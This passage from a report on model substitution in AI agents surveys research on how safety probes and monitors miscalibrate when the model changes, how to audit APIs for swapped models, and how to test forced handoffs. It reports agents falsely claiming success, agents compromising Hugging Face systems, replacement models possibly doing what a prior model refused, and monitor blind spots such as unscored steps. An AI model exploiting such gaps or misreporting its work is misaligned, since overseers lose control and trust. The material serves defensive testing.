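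Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, measured how many harmless cases a probe flags if its threshold stays fixed, which Duan did not. They trained probes to detect harmful prompts and set each threshold to flag 1% of harmless ones. They then kept both fixed while they replaced the model with an updated version. Their main results cover 18 combinations of model update and dataset.

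The false-positive rate, the share of harmless prompts flagged, rose most when the instruction-following version of Mistral-7B replaced the base model, which had learned only to continue text. It rose from 1.01% to 15.12%, while the AUROC fell only from 0.917 to 0.911. Across the 18 cells, the false-positive rate at least doubled in ten and fell by more than half in one, but no AUROC changed by more than 0.0058.

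Eight of the ten increases came from one group of nine cells, most of which replaced a base model with its instruction-following version. That switch is unlikely for a running agent. The other nine cells covered later training steps and new releases of instruction-following models, and the false-positive rate moved that far in only three of them. The two groups also used different prompt formats, so the kind of update may not explain the whole difference.

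Four cells in the second group cover upgrades from one released assistant model to the next, so they are the closest to a real model substitution.

| Upgrade | Harmless prompts flagged, relative to before | Harmful prompts flagged | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-Instruct v0.1 to v0.2 | 0.06 times | 73.8% to 36.5% | 0.978 to 0.973 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct to Llama-3.1 | 2.3 times | 77.3% to 83.9% | 0.981 to 0.981 |
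| Qwen2-7B-Instruct to Qwen2.5 | 1.03 times | 74.3% to 69.7% | 0.979 to 0.975 |
| Phi-3-mini to Phi-3.5-mini | 1.2 times | 73.2% to 74.1% | 0.978 to 0.977 |

After the Mistral upgrade, the monitor missed almost two thirds of harmful prompts, up from about a quarter. It raised very few false alarms, so they were unlikely to lead anyone to investigate. The Qwen upgrade shows that a steady false-positive rate doesn't guarantee steady detection. Four upgrades are too few to estimate how often either problem occurs. The standard text placed before each prompt also changed in the Llama and Qwen upgrades, which may have affected the scores.

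A monitor's false-positive rate can also rise for one kind of work while barely changing overall. Shire and Kim tested harmless prompts that sound dangerous, such as a question about how to kill a computer process. The probes flagged 2.2 times as many of these after the Phi upgrade and 2.4 times as many after the Qwen upgrade, although the overall false-positive rate hardly changed either time. A monitor on a security-testing agent could therefore raise more than twice as many false alarms after such a switch.

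Training a model to be safer can disturb its monitor more than ordinary training does. Shire and Kim trained copies of one Mistral model for 25 steps on different datasets. After training on general instructions, the probes' false-positive rate was 1.6 times its target at the worst layer. After training on one of the safety datasets, it was 21 times its target. The probes also caught more harmful prompts after the safety training, so the problem was too many false alarms. These figures come from a single training run on each dataset.

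### Two definitions of a broken monitor

The two studies define failure differently. Duan counts a probe as failed if its AUROC falls by at least 0.05 or ends below 0.70. None of the 18 cells in the later study meets either condition. Shire and Kim count a probe as failed if its false-positive rate at the old threshold at least doubles or falls to half or less, which happens in 11 of the 18 cells.

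The second definition is closer to what matters for an operator who leaves the threshold alone, because reviewers receive alarms, not rankings. But checking the false-positive rate can also miss a broken monitor. In the worked example, suppose the harmless scores stay the same after the switch but the mean harmful score falls from 3 to 1. The monitor still flags exactly 1% of harmless actions, but it catches only 9% of harmful ones, down from 75%. Duan's criteria would detect the problem because the AUROC falls to 0.76, but a check that uses only harmless cases would miss it.

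An operator therefore needs harmless cases to measure false alarms and known harmful cases to measure detection, both at the threshold in use. Harmless cases are usually much easier to collect. Shire and Kim tested how well harmless cases work alone, using 156 combinations of update, dataset and layer from their first group. They counted how many stored harmless prompts reached the old threshold. This check identified 94% of the combinations in which the false-positive rate had doubled or halved, while a rule based on Duan's AUROC criteria identified only 2%. The check also flagged 11% of the other combinations.

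The studies also differ on how much fine-tuning harms the ranking. After the most common kind of fine-tuning, the median fall in AUROC was 0.037 in Duan's study and about 0.009 in Shire and Kim's later one. Shire and Kim cannot explain the gap, since the models, data and tasks all differed. The choice of layers may explain part of it, because their figure comes from the layer that worked best before the update, while Duan's combines six layers.

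### Repairing a probe

The repair that takes the least work is to reset the threshold. The operator runs stored harmless prompts through the new model, scores them with the old probe, and sets the threshold at the score that 1% of them reach. With 1,000 stored prompts, this brought the average false-positive rate to between 0.98% and 1.02%, against a target of 1%, in all nine cells of Shire and Kim's first group.

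Re-setting the threshold does not necessarily restore detection. In the cell with the largest rise, the probe caught 39.6% of harmful prompts before the update. After the update, with the old threshold, it caught 79.1% but also flagged 15% of harmless prompts. Re-setting the threshold removed the extra false alarms but lowered detection to 35.1%, slightly below its level before the update.

The stored prompts also have to resemble the agent's real work. Shire and Kim cite an anonymous study in which resetting the threshold worked only when the harmless examples came from the same population as those first used to set it. For an agent that may take over a task partway through, the stored prompts should therefore include histories that another model wrote. They also need protection, since an attacker who can add to them may be able to raise the threshold.

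Duan's repair, called realignment, converts the new model's internal states into approximations of the old model's so that the old probe can read them. The operator computes the conversion by running the same unlabelled prompts through both models. Duan tried this in 216 cells, of which 111 needed repair, and it succeeded in all 111. The standard for success was modest: a repair counted if it recovered half of the lost AUROC or brought it back above 0.70. Probes for personal information did much better than that, with an AUROC of 0.85 to 0.86 after realignment, compared with 0.855 on the original models.

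Realigning a probe may still leave its threshold wrong. Shire and Kim tested two kinds of map in 27 cases each. The false-positive rate missed its target by more than a factor of 1.5 in all 27 cases with one kind and in 13 with the other. Operators should therefore check the threshold after realigning a probe.

Realignment also requires the old model's internal states, so after a withdrawal it is possible only if the operator still has the old model or saved its states on a suitable set of prompts. For an outage, the operator has to prepare whichever repair it uses in advance and store a separate threshold for each backup model. To apply the right threshold, the monitoring software must identify which model is answering. In a silent switch, it would keep comparing model B's scores with model A's threshold.

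### Moving a probe to an unrelated model

Both studies concern changes to a single model or its successor. An unrelated model may have a different number of layers or represent the same information with entirely different numbers. In *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, Bakker and Louizos (2026) moved ordinary probes between Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, which have the same number of layers and internal states of the same length. The transferred probes did no better than chance.

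Their alternative describes each case by how it compares with a fixed set of examples, called anchors. The method joins the model's internal states from all layers into one long list of numbers, x. It does the same for each anchor a and computes the angle between the two lists:

angle = arccos(x · a / (|x| |a|))

With 600 anchors, each case becomes a list of 600 angles, whatever the size of the model. If two models represent the same examples as similar, their lists will also be similar, and a probe trained on one model's angles may work on the other's. The operator has to run the anchors through the new model once but does not need to label any of its answers.

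Bakker and Louizos tested this on two sets of prompts. The probes predicted whether a separate safety classifier would judge a model's answer unsafe. The table gives the AUROC as a percentage, where 50% is chance. For each transfer, they used the source model whose probe had worked best on the other models in their group of six.

| Where the probe ran | BeaverTails | Toxic-chat |
|---|---|---|
| The model it was trained on | 94.9% | 87.5% |
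| Another model in the group of six | 86.4% | 83.6% |
| OLMo-3-7B | 79.2% | 87.6% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 63.0% | 72.6% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 57.5% | 66.9% |

Within the group, the transferred probes kept about 85% of their advantage over chance. On the three outside models, their performance ranged from as good as before to barely better than chance. The BeaverTails figures for the outside models are imprecise because those models gave very few unsafe answers.

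At a fixed false-positive rate of 10%, the transferred probes lost more performance than the AUROCs suggest. An operator would also have to set a threshold on the new model, because a high AUROC does not show that the old threshold still fits.

A monitor may be especially hard to carry over to a much weaker model. On general-knowledge questions, a probe transferred from a Llama model with 1 billion parameters to one with 70 billion worked almost as well as a probe trained on the larger model. A probe transferred in the opposite direction did little better than chance. Safety fallbacks and cost routing often move an agent to a less capable model, although rarely to one as small as 1 billion parameters.

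### Monitors that read the model's reasoning

A monitor that reads text can run on any model's output, but models differ in how they write. In *OwlSight*, Yan, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model to read another model's reasoning and judge whether it shows a behaviour the user describes. They cite an incident in which OpenAI agents compromised systems at Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's later analysis, a monitor of the agents' reasoning would have alerted the company's security team more than a day before the breach.

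The researchers tested OwlSight, with its threshold fixed, on reasoning from two models absent from its training data, Kimi-K2.6 and GLM-5.3-Flash. The score is the share of positive cases detected multiplied by the share of negative cases cleared, times 100, so a monitor that gets 90% of each right scores 81. The table uses the results for narrowly described behaviours.

| Behaviour | Standard test | Kimi-K2.6 | GLM-5.3-Flash |
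|---|---|---|---|
| Relying on a particular skill it was given | 75.9 | 82.1 | 76.0 |
| Giving in to a suggested answer | 78.5 | 86.1 | 75.5 |
| Being guided by a particular instruction | 38.8 | 38.1 | 15.4 |

The first two behaviours were about as easy to detect in the new models' reasoning as in the original model's. For the third, the score stayed the same with Kimi but fell by more than half with GLM. An operator who had tested only one behaviour, or only one new model, could easily have missed this drop. The sets of tasks may differ between columns, so small gaps in the table mean little.

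The combined score does not show which error increased. A score of 15.4 could mean that the monitor detects 16% of positive cases and clears 96% of negative ones, or the reverse. The first monitor would miss most positive cases, and the second would give reviewers far too many false alarms. This test of new models also left out sabotage and privacy leaks, which would matter more for an agent with access to company files.

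A general-purpose language model was no more consistent as a monitor when the monitored model changed. GPT-5.6 Luna scored 35.9 on the standard test for detecting when a model gives in to a suggested answer, but 20.7 on GLM's reasoning and 4.8 on Kimi's.

A new model might also write down less of its reasoning. When Yan and colleagues shortened the reasoning but kept its main steps, OwlSight's average score over 11 kinds of behaviour fell from 69.6 to 65.5. When they weakened the clues without changing the meaning, it fell to 63.5. Both losses are moderate, but the monitor still had reasoning to read in both tests.

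### Monitors that read the agent's actions

The strongest evidence that a monitor's alarm rate can stay steady on a new model comes from Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) in *OpenClawBench*. They collected about 31,000 agent runs by six models and labelled the runs where the agent acted unreliably, for example by ignoring an error or writing to an outside system too early. They then fine-tuned Gemma 3 12B to detect these problems.

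The detector was tested on 455 runs by GPT-OSS-20B, a model whose runs were all left out of the detector's training. It scored 0.767 on F1, a measure that combines the share of problems found with the share of alarms that are correct. A version trained on runs by all six models scored 0.793. The detector trained without GPT-OSS-20B flagged 16.0% of the runs, the same as the share labelled as problems.

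The detector flagged about as many runs as had problems, but some of them were the wrong runs. Its F1 score implies that it caught about 56 of the 73 problem runs, missed 17 and flagged 17 normal ones. That is a false-positive rate of about 4%, a good result for a model it was not trained on. Training on five different models may have helped by making the detector less dependent on any one model's style, though the study did not test this.

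Detectors without this training raised far too many alarms. In a test where 14.8% of runs had a problem, GPT-5.4 flagged 41.6% and the original Gemma model flagged 49.8%. An operator who simply asks a language model to watch an agent may have a monitor that flags too many runs even before any switch.

These results depend on labels produced mostly by a language model, although the labels matched human judgments in 93% of 300 checked runs. All six models worked in the same harness on the same kind of tasks, so the test does not cover a switch that changes the tools or the format of the logs.

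The harness may explain why some patterns carry over between models. In *Automata from Agent Traces*, Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues (2026) reduced each run to a sequence of action types, such as searching a database or replying to a customer, then built a state machine, a diagram of which action can follow which. On tau2-bench's customer-service tasks, one state machine built from four models' runs fitted every model's runs perfectly.

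However, the same sequence of actions did not predict failure equally well for every model. The researchers trained a classifier to predict failed tasks from features of each run, including how often it visited each state and how surprising its steps were. AUROC averaged 0.877 when the training and test runs came from the same model and 0.786 when they came from different models, a loss of about a quarter of the classifier's advantage over chance. A check for impossible sequences of actions might still work after a switch among these models, but a predictor of failure would need to be tested again.

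In all three studies of text and action monitors, a single model produced each run from start to finish, so none of them tested a monitor on a run that switched models partway through.

### Monitors that add up evidence

Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues (2026), in *CURA*, describe a monitor for agents that operate a desktop computer. At each step, it combines signals such as the amount of text written, unusual changes on the screen, and phrases like "going in circles". It adds these up with a rule from industrial quality control:

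W(now) = max(0, W(previous) + S − 0.5)

S is the evidence of trouble at the current step, and the monitor raises an alarm when the total, W, reaches the threshold. The researchers used only successful runs to set the threshold so that, with 95% confidence, at most 10% of successful runs would raise an alarm. The measured false-alarm rate was 6.6%, and the monitor detected 42.3% of failures, typically 31 steps before the end.

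The guarantee applies only to runs like the successful ones used to set the threshold. Kumar and colleagues warn that the monitor needs recalibrating when the distribution of runs changes, as it can when a different model takes over.

When a monitor adds up evidence over many steps, even a small difference between models matters. Suppose S averages 0 on model A's successful runs. The total then tends to fall by 0.5 at each step, so it stays near zero. If model B writes more, S might average 0.7. The total would then rise by about 0.2 per step and reach about 20 after 100 steps, even if nothing had gone wrong. In a long enough task, B would eventually set off the alarm, whatever the threshold.

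An alarm can also cause a switch. In one of the researchers' set-ups, an alarm made a stronger model take over the planning, which rescued 23 of 70 failed tasks. If the monitor keeps running after the switch, its threshold no longer matches the agent it monitors.

The agent's own report is a poor replacement for a monitor. The agent claimed success in 64 of 71 failed runs. The reliability of such claims also depends on the model. When the main agent reported that it had finished, it was right 81% of the time, compared with only 45% for an agent based on the smaller UI-TARS-1.5-7B on the same tasks.

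### Monitors with nothing to read

A switch can also remove a monitor's input entirely. A probe needs the model's internal states, which companies generally do not provide through their APIs. If an operator runs a probe on an open model and then fails over to another company's hosted model, the probe has no input. Choosing a new threshold or using anchors would not help, because both methods need the new model's internal states. The new provider may run its own probes, but the operator would not normally know their thresholds or receive their scores.

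A monitor that reads the model's reasoning has a similar problem if the new model's reasoning is hidden or only summarized. Monitors that read tool calls and their results are less affected because the harness handles those whichever model is running.

Even when a probe can read the new model, the published tests don't show how well it would work in a handoff. The tests by Shire and Kim used models with up to 9 billion parameters and kept the prompts the same before and after each update. In a handoff, the text may change along with the model, because the receiving model reads a long history that another model wrote. Length alone can be a problem. Kramár and colleagues found that probes trained on short inputs did poorly on long ones.

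The effect of a missing input also depends on how the monitor's code handles a missing score. If the code records it as zero, every action will pass, and the dashboard will show no suspicious actions. If the code treats it as an alarm, the agent will stop at its first step after the switch, and the operator will at least find out that no monitor is watching it.

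## How to tell that a different model answered

An operator needs to know which model took each step to apply the right monitor threshold and to investigate accidents such as a deleted folder. The easiest evidence to get is the record that the provider or gateway returns with each response.

### Records from the provider or gateway

A model name in a response is the server's report of which model answered. If the provider is honest and its software works, this name is the most useful evidence, because it applies to a single step. Users confirmed the ChatGPT and Codex switches from names in logs and technical data. Anthropic's fallback marker also shows where in a response the model changed.

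The model name can be wrong even if nobody is cheating. Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, cite a bug report that the server in LM Studio, a program for running models on one's own computer, ignored the model name in the request when only one model was running. An operator who logged the requested name could have recorded the wrong model at every step. Logging the name in the response is better, but a carelessly built gateway may copy that name from the request, and whoever runs the gateway can falsify it.

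Changes in other response fields can be signs of a switch. Lin, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways*, held 25-turn conversations through ten commercial gateways and recorded two of these fields. One is the system fingerprint, a code that typically changes when the provider replaces the model. The other is the number of cached tokens, which measures how much of the history the server has already processed and stored. This number drops after a switch because the new model has no stored copy of the history.

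On OpenAI's own service, the GPT-4o conversations had one fingerprint, and 48.7% of the input came from the cache. On one gateway, they had four fingerprints, and 4.2% of the input came from the cache. These results are consistent with a model switch, but the gateway may instead have removed part of the conversation history. A second gateway had two fingerprints, although a classifier attributed 91% of its answers to GPT-4o and they were as accurate about early details as the answers from OpenAI's service. An extra fingerprint is therefore worth investigating, but it doesn't prove that a different model answered.

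### Asking the model what it is

Models can often name their family but not their specific model. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) reports that four reasoning models gave the right family in 314 of 320 trials and never gave their specific model name. Asking the billing agent which model it is would not reveal a switch from Fable 5 to Opus 4.8, because both could correctly answer "Claude".

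A wrong answer about identity is also weak evidence that a different model answered. In *STEMMA*, Krishna and Jain (2026) hid questions about identity inside puzzles, stories and pictures. Depending on the model, between 0% and 82% of conversations ended with the model directly claiming a false identity. The rate was 61% for Kimi K2.5 but 11% for Kimi K2.6. They designed the questions to cause confusion, so a plain question would probably produce fewer false claims. They suspect that models pick up false identities when developers train them on other models' answers.

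A provider can also control how a model answers when asked which model it is, either by adding "You are Llama" to the system prompt or by recognising the question and sending it to the genuine model. Partway through a task, a model may also treat another model's work in the history as its own. In the takeover tests, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 both referred to a report by DeepSeek V4 Pro as their own.

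### Comparing two sets of answers

An auditor who distrusts the records can test whether the service's answers look like those of the advertised model. Cai, Shi and colleagues state this problem formally in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*. For a prompt x, let P(y | x) be the probability that the advertised model writes the answer y, and let Q(y | x) be the same probability for the service. The auditor tests the hypothesis that Q = P for every prompt. If the provider sends a share ρ of requests to a substitute model R, then:

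Q = (1 − ρ) × P + ρ × R

An audit's false-alarm rate is the chance that it flags an honest service, and its power is the chance that it flags a service that is substituting a different model. An audit with a power of 0.69 would catch about 69 of 100 substituting services and miss the rest.

Checking whether the text is identical doesn't work, even with random sampling turned off. When Cai and colleagues sent 100 prompts to several services, the answers never exactly matched those from their own copies of the models. *BlockLock* (2026) traces one such mismatch in a model answering a single request. At the 280th step, a tiny numerical difference lowered one candidate token's score from 24.625 to 24.5. Another token then ranked first, and the rest of the answer diverged.

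### The rank-based uniformity test

Zhu and colleagues' test asks whether the service's answers are as typical of the genuine model as that model's own answers are. It has five steps:

1. Choose 100 ordinary user prompts and send each one to the service once.
2. Run a genuine copy of the model 100 times on each prompt, with the same settings.
3. Score every answer by how unusual its tokens are. The genuine model ranks all possible next tokens from most to least likely, and the score is the average logarithm of the ranks of the tokens in the answer.
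4. For each prompt, find the position r of the service's answer among the 100 local answers:

   r = (local answers with a lower score + U × local answers with the same score) / 100

Here U is a random number between 0 and 1 that breaks ties. The fifth step is to check whether the 100 positions are spread evenly between 0 and 1.

If the models are the same, about ten of the 100 answers should fall in the most unusual tenth. If 30 do, the service is probably running something else. To measure the unevenness, the test sorts the positions from smallest to largest and computes:

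ω² = 1/(12n) + Σ ((2i − 1)/(2n) − r₍ᵢ₎)²

With 100 prompts, the test compares the sorted positions with the evenly spaced values 0.005, 0.015 and so on up to 0.995. It flags the service if an honest one would produce a difference at least this large less than 5% of the time.

The auditor must have the model's weights, which rules out Claude and the main GPT models, and must know the service's settings. The provider must also treat the test prompts like any others. Using ordinary prompts makes them hard to single out, but Zhu and colleagues did not test a provider that knew the method and tried to defeat it.

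The test's score is its average statistical power over all substitution rates from 0% to 100%. An audit that flagged 5% of services at random would score 0.05. The test scored between 0.39 and 0.64 when the substitute was a 4-bit version of the same model, but only 0.05 for 8-bit versions of Gemma and Mistral, which is no better than flagging at random. It scored between 0.86 and 0.90 when the provider kept the genuine model but secretly added a jailbreak to the system prompt. A positive result can therefore mean that the model is right but its instructions have changed.

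A test can mistake a missing space for a change of model. A rival test that compares answers character by character flagged one Mistral service every time because the service left out the space at the start of each answer. After the researchers restored the space, the test flagged the service 21% of the time.

### Compressed models and part-time substitution

A compressed model is hard to detect because it writes almost the same text as the original. Cai and colleagues trained classifiers to distinguish full-precision models from their 8-bit versions, and the classifiers were right about half the time, no better than guessing. In earlier work, the same kind of classifier had told different models apart with about 98% accuracy. Benchmark scores hardly help either, since compression barely changes them. Llama 3 70B scored 78.2% on a general-knowledge test, and its 8-bit version scored 77.8%.

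Substitution is harder to detect when only some of the answers come from the other model. When 20% of a large Llama model's answers came from its 8-bit version, a standard test's chance of detecting the substitution fell to about 5%, the same as its false-alarm rate.

The probabilities that a model assigns to its tokens give a much stronger signal than text alone. But not all providers return these probabilities, which also vary slightly with hardware and software even when the model is the same.

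### Allowing for honest differences

Honest providers run the same model with different settings. They may choose a different temperature (which controls how random the answers are), discourage repetition or add a default system prompt, often without documenting it. An auditor who assumes one set of settings can mistake any of these for a substitution.

*API-TAIL* separates the two by looking at how the unusual answers are distributed. A change of settings tends to make all the answers somewhat more or less surprising, while part-time substitution adds a few very surprising ones. The audit sends 200 prompts and gives each answer a score based on the claimed model:

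z = (total surprise of the tokens − expected surprise) / standard deviation

It then finds the temperature at which the scores add up to roughly zero, which removes most of the effect of the provider's settings. It counts the answers that still score above 3. The researchers set the limit for this count by running the genuine model under 16 to 19 legitimate configurations and allowing for the one that produced the largest number of unusual answers. For long answers from Qwen3.8-27B, the limit was five out of 200.

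The researchers collected 143,955 responses. They tested for false alarms on 26 ordinary honest endpoints, 17 serving Qwen3.8-27B and nine serving Gemma-4-31B, and found a rate of at most 6.9% on each. When the audit did not allow for repetition penalties, it flagged the Qwen developer's own service 27% of the time.

Power was measured by mixing real answers from substitute models with answers from the claimed model. At 10% substitution, about 20 of the 200 answers came from the substitute. Power was at least 0.69 in 13 of 16 settings, with a median of 0.99 across all 16. The three settings with lower power all involved Qwen3.6-27B, the previous release of the claimed model.

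| Source of the Qwen3.6-27B answers | Power with 200 requests | Power with 400 requests |
|---|---|---|
| Outside provider, short answers | 0.33 | 0.62 |
| Developer's platform, short answers | 0.42 | 0.71 |
| Developer's platform, long answers | 0.00 | 0.00 |

More requests help in the first two cases but not in the third, where power stayed at or below 0.07 even with 25% substitution.

Even a low false-alarm rate can produce many false accusations if substitution is rare. Suppose 10 of 100 services replace 10% of their answers. An audit that detects 69% of such services and wrongly flags 6.9% of honest ones would flag about seven substituting services and about six honest ones. A second audit with new prompts would clear most of the honest ones.

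The false-alarm result also leaves out ten endpoints with unusual features, such as 4-bit weights or a provider's own system prompt. One Qwen endpoint that openly adds a system prompt failed 79% of audits with short answers and 99% with long ones. If a provider fails this audit, the operator should therefore ask about the provider's settings before concluding that the provider swapped the model.

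### How many requests an audit needs

An audit can detect a substitute model only if that model answers at least one of the auditor's requests. For a 95% chance of getting at least one such answer, the auditor needs 29 requests if the provider replaces a random 10% of answers, and 299 if it replaces 1%. These are minimums, because the auditor must also recognise the substitute's answers.

An audit called IRIS comes close to this minimum by asking for random digits, which models choose with biases that differ from model to model. Zhang, Zhang and Qin (2026) found in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* that, for a typical pair of distinct commercial models, 32 requests were enough to rank a service with 10% substitution as more suspicious than an honest one 95% of the time, and 64 were enough for 5% substitution. When two models' answers overlap heavily, halving the substitution rate roughly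 quadruples the number of requests needed, rather than doubling it.

| Audit | Requests to the service | What the auditor needs |
|---|---|---|
| Uniformity test, Zhu and colleagues | 100 | The model's weights and 10,000 local answers |
| *API-TAIL* | 200 | The model's weights and 2 to 8 minutes on one GPU |
| IRIS, Zhang, Zhang and Qin | 80, for 30% substitution | Trusted access to the claimed model |
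| Gateway audit, Lin and colleagues | 275 per model | Trusted access to the claimed model |

The last two audits also work for closed models, but they need a trusted source of the real model's answers, usually the developer's own service. They can reveal that a gateway has substituted another model, but not whether the developer itself serves the model it advertises.

IRIS detected 30% substitution 85% of the time, with a false-alarm rate of 1.7%. The detection figure excludes 54 of the 272 model pairs because they were too hard to tell apart, and many of those were close relatives. API-TAIL also did worst with the previous release of the same model. Safety fallbacks usually switch to an older model from the same company, so these audits may be weakest for one of the most common kinds of switch.

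A provider can also easily recognise a request for random digits and send it to the genuine model. Zhang, Zhang and Qin cite a study in which a weaker model learned to imitate another model's fingerprint.

### Identity and behaviour

A correct model name doesn't guarantee the same behaviour. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested three "shadow APIs", unofficial services that resell access to well-known models. Of 24 endpoints, 11 failed an identity check, including two sold as GPT-5 whose answers looked like those of GLM-4-9B, a small open model. The endpoints sold as Gemini 2.5 Flash all passed, but they answered only about 37% of medical exam questions correctly, compared with 84% for Google's own service. The researchers could not establish the cause of this gap.

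A different model is not always less safe. One service's "DeepSeek-Chat" appeared to be a small Gemma model. Its answers were more harmful than the official service's under one kind of jailbreak and less harmful under another. An operator who detects a substitution therefore still has to test how the substitute behaves.

The software that runs a model can also change its behaviour. In *The Silent Hyperparameter*, Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026) ran the same weights on several serving programs, with the same settings and hardware. One small reasoning model's score on a mathematics test varied by 16.6 percentage points, though most of the models varied much less. That small model's vulnerability to jailbreaks varied by 8.9 points, so moving an agent to another host of the same model, as Sierra does, could affect its refusals.

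Tool calls are a particular risk for agents. In *Measuring the Serving Stack Instead of the Model*, Tang and Zheng (2026) sent the same kind of tool request to small open models through four serving programs. With default settings, one program rejected the request for some models, another rejected it for every model tested, and the other two could return the call as ordinary text. The harness recorded some rejections as if the model had chosen not to use a tool. A change of host could therefore disable a tool that the agent relies on for a safety check, while the log still shows the right model name.

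### Which model took one dangerous step

Statistical audits can show that a service mixes models, but not which model deleted a particular folder. IRIS uses questions designed to tell models apart, yet it identified the right model among 17 only 68% of the time from one answer. It needed 32 answers to reach 98%. An agent can delete a folder with one short tool call, which probably contains much less evidence of which model wrote it than an answer to one of those questions.

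Suppose an audit correctly finds that a substitute handles 10% of requests. Suppose also that 30% of the substitute's steps look unusual for the advertised model, compared with 1% of the advertised model's own steps. If the deletion looks unusual, the chance that the substitute made it rises from 10% to 77%. If the deletion looks normal, the chance falls only to 7%, so a normal-looking step is weak evidence that the advertised model made it.

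Starting from 10% may be a mistake, because safety fallbacks and failovers don't happen at random. An audit that sends harmless prompts on a quiet day could find no substitution, even if another model handles most of the agent's risky steps. Asking the service again afterwards doesn't help either, since a different model may answer the second time.

### Attested hardware

A trusted execution environment could in principle identify the model behind a single response. It is a protected area of a processor that the machine's owner cannot secretly alter. The hardware can produce a signed statement, called an attestation, that lists the software and weights it loaded. The user compares the attestation with a published fingerprint of the genuine model's files. If the system also ties each response to the attestation, a log can show which weights produced each step.

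Cai and colleagues measured how much the protection slowed an 8-billion-parameter Llama model running on one Nvidia H100 processor. With 64 requests at once, the protection reduced total output by 2.9% and increased the wait for the first token by 16%. With a single request, output fell by 15%. The main obstacle in 2025 was adoption, since a provider has to install suitable hardware, offer attestations and publish something to check them against.

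Signing responses with an ordinary digital signature is easier for a provider than attestation. The signature would stop a gateway from changing the model name unnoticed, but the user would still have to trust the provider to sign the right name. Attestation instead requires trust in the hardware manufacturer. Neither method tests the model's behaviour, so an agent running a correctly identified model could still delete the payroll folder.

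## How to test an agent under substitution and limit the damage

A correct log can show which model deleted a folder, but only after the deletion. To learn in advance what a replacement model will do, a team has to switch models on purpose in a copy of the agent's environment, where mistakes do no damage.

### Listing the models and testing each one alone

The team first lists every model that could serve any part of the agent, including models that other companies choose. Anthropic, for example, doesn't publish its API's default fallbacks for each model. OpenAI warns security customers that the model behind an alias, a general name that stands for a specific model, can change. Error handlers and background workers may also send their own requests, with different fallback settings from the main agent's.

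Models that review the agent's work belong on the list too. Anthropic's *permission modes* describes an "auto mode" in Claude Code, in which a classifier model reviews actions before they run. The default classifier is Claude Sonnet 5. If Sonnet 5 is unavailable, the model running the session reviews the actions instead, except in Fable sessions, where an Opus model does. An outage could therefore leave an agent's model reviewing its own actions.

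Next, the team runs each model alone from a fresh start, with the same harness, tools and tasks. The tasks must give the agent a real chance to break a rule. For example, a test of whether a model wrongly deletes backups must contain backups. The team should record useful work as well as violations. *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* leaves out tasks that a model can't solve alone, but a count of violations should include them, because the model may still delete files while trying.

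### Forcing a switch

Gonuguntla (2026), in *The Replay Gap*, gives a method for switching models partway through a run and measuring the effect:

1. Let model A work on a task to the end, and record every action.
2. Choose a step at which to switch.
3. Start a fresh copy of the environment and repeat A's recorded actions up to that step.
4. Give model B the history so far and let it finish the task.
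5. From the same step, let A finish the task again in another fresh copy.

The fifth step is the control. It shows how much a run changes when nobody switches the model.

Gonuguntla applied the method to software repairs with two small Qwen3 models, which had 4 billion and 14 billion parameters. The copies were accurate, since the repeated commands gave the same return codes as before in 707 of 708 cases. When the smaller model took over from the larger one early in a run, its first action differed from the original in 77% of cases, compared with 6% for the larger model in the control runs.

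The smaller model was much less consistent. Its control runs diverged from the original at some point in at least 90% of cases, even with random sampling turned off. Without a control, a team could easily blame the switch for this ordinary variation.

Stored logs are a poor substitute for live runs. Gonuguntla tried to predict the result of each switch from a log of the second model working alone. Only five switches either were predicted to succeed or did succeed, and the prediction was wrong for all five. This evidence is limited because the models solved very few tasks, but the reason for the failure is general. Once the second model takes an action that differs from the log, the logged files and tool results no longer match what it would see.

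Logs can still support a quick first check. Khraishi and colleagues recommend a "handoff regression" test, which gives stored conversations to a candidate model before it is deployed. This works for B's first response, because B hasn't yet changed the environment. To test B's later responses, the team needs a live copy of the environment.

The table gives five useful switch points.

| Switch point | How to force it | What to check |
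|---|---|---|
| Before a tool call | Discard the call that A has just written and ask B for the next step | Whether B stays within scope and takes the same precautions |
| During a tool call | Let the tool act, then cut the connection before the result returns | Whether B finds out what happened before it tries again |
| After a tool result | Switch once the result is in the history, and put a planted instruction in some results | Whether B misreads the result, repeats the call or obeys the instruction |
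| After a refusal | Have A or its classifier refuse, then send B the same request | Whether B does what A refused to do |
| After a planted error | Put a known mistake in A's files and a false report of it in the history | Whether B finds the mistake, repairs it and corrects the report |

The last test needs a control in which B takes over the same task without the mistake. If B does badly in both versions, the handoff itself is probably the problem. If B does badly only with the mistake, the team should work on how B checks what it inherits. The team should use fixed rules or hidden tests to check the final files, because B's report may repeat A's false claim.

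Long and short tasks need different switch points. Ganz and colleagues based theirs on typical run lengths for easy, medium and hard tasks. Switching every task at step 40, for example, would mostly test hard tasks, because the easy ones would already have ended. They also compared methods only on tasks where a switch occurred under every method. A run that finishes before its planned switch doesn't test the handoff, so counting it would make switching look safer than it is.

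### Failing the monitor and testing the return

If the same provider or gateway serves a model and its monitor, one outage can remove both. The team should therefore block the model alone, the monitor alone, and then both. Each time, the harness should submit a forbidden tool call that the team wrote in advance, so that the test doesn't depend on whether B misbehaves.

Claude Code denies an action if Anthropic's server reviews the session but returns no verdict on that action. If a gateway drops the request for review, Claude Code sends the action to its own classifier instead. Neither case lets the action run without a review, but falling back to the classifier can change which model does the reviewing.

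Codex can also use a second agent to review requests to leave its sandbox. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, Codex distinguishes a timeout from a denial and tells the main agent that a timeout doesn't prove the action is unsafe. This message is accurate, but a team should check that the replacement model doesn't treat it as permission to reach the same result another way.

The return to the original model needs its own test. Anthropic's API may go back to the original model at any time, whereas Anthropic advises developers who write their own retries to stay on the fallback model. In this test, model A starts the task, model B takes over for several steps, and A resumes. The team can then check whether A follows a restriction that the user added while B was running, and whether A repeats a payment that B already made. The team should also confirm that the monitor is using A's threshold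 again.

### What Inspect records

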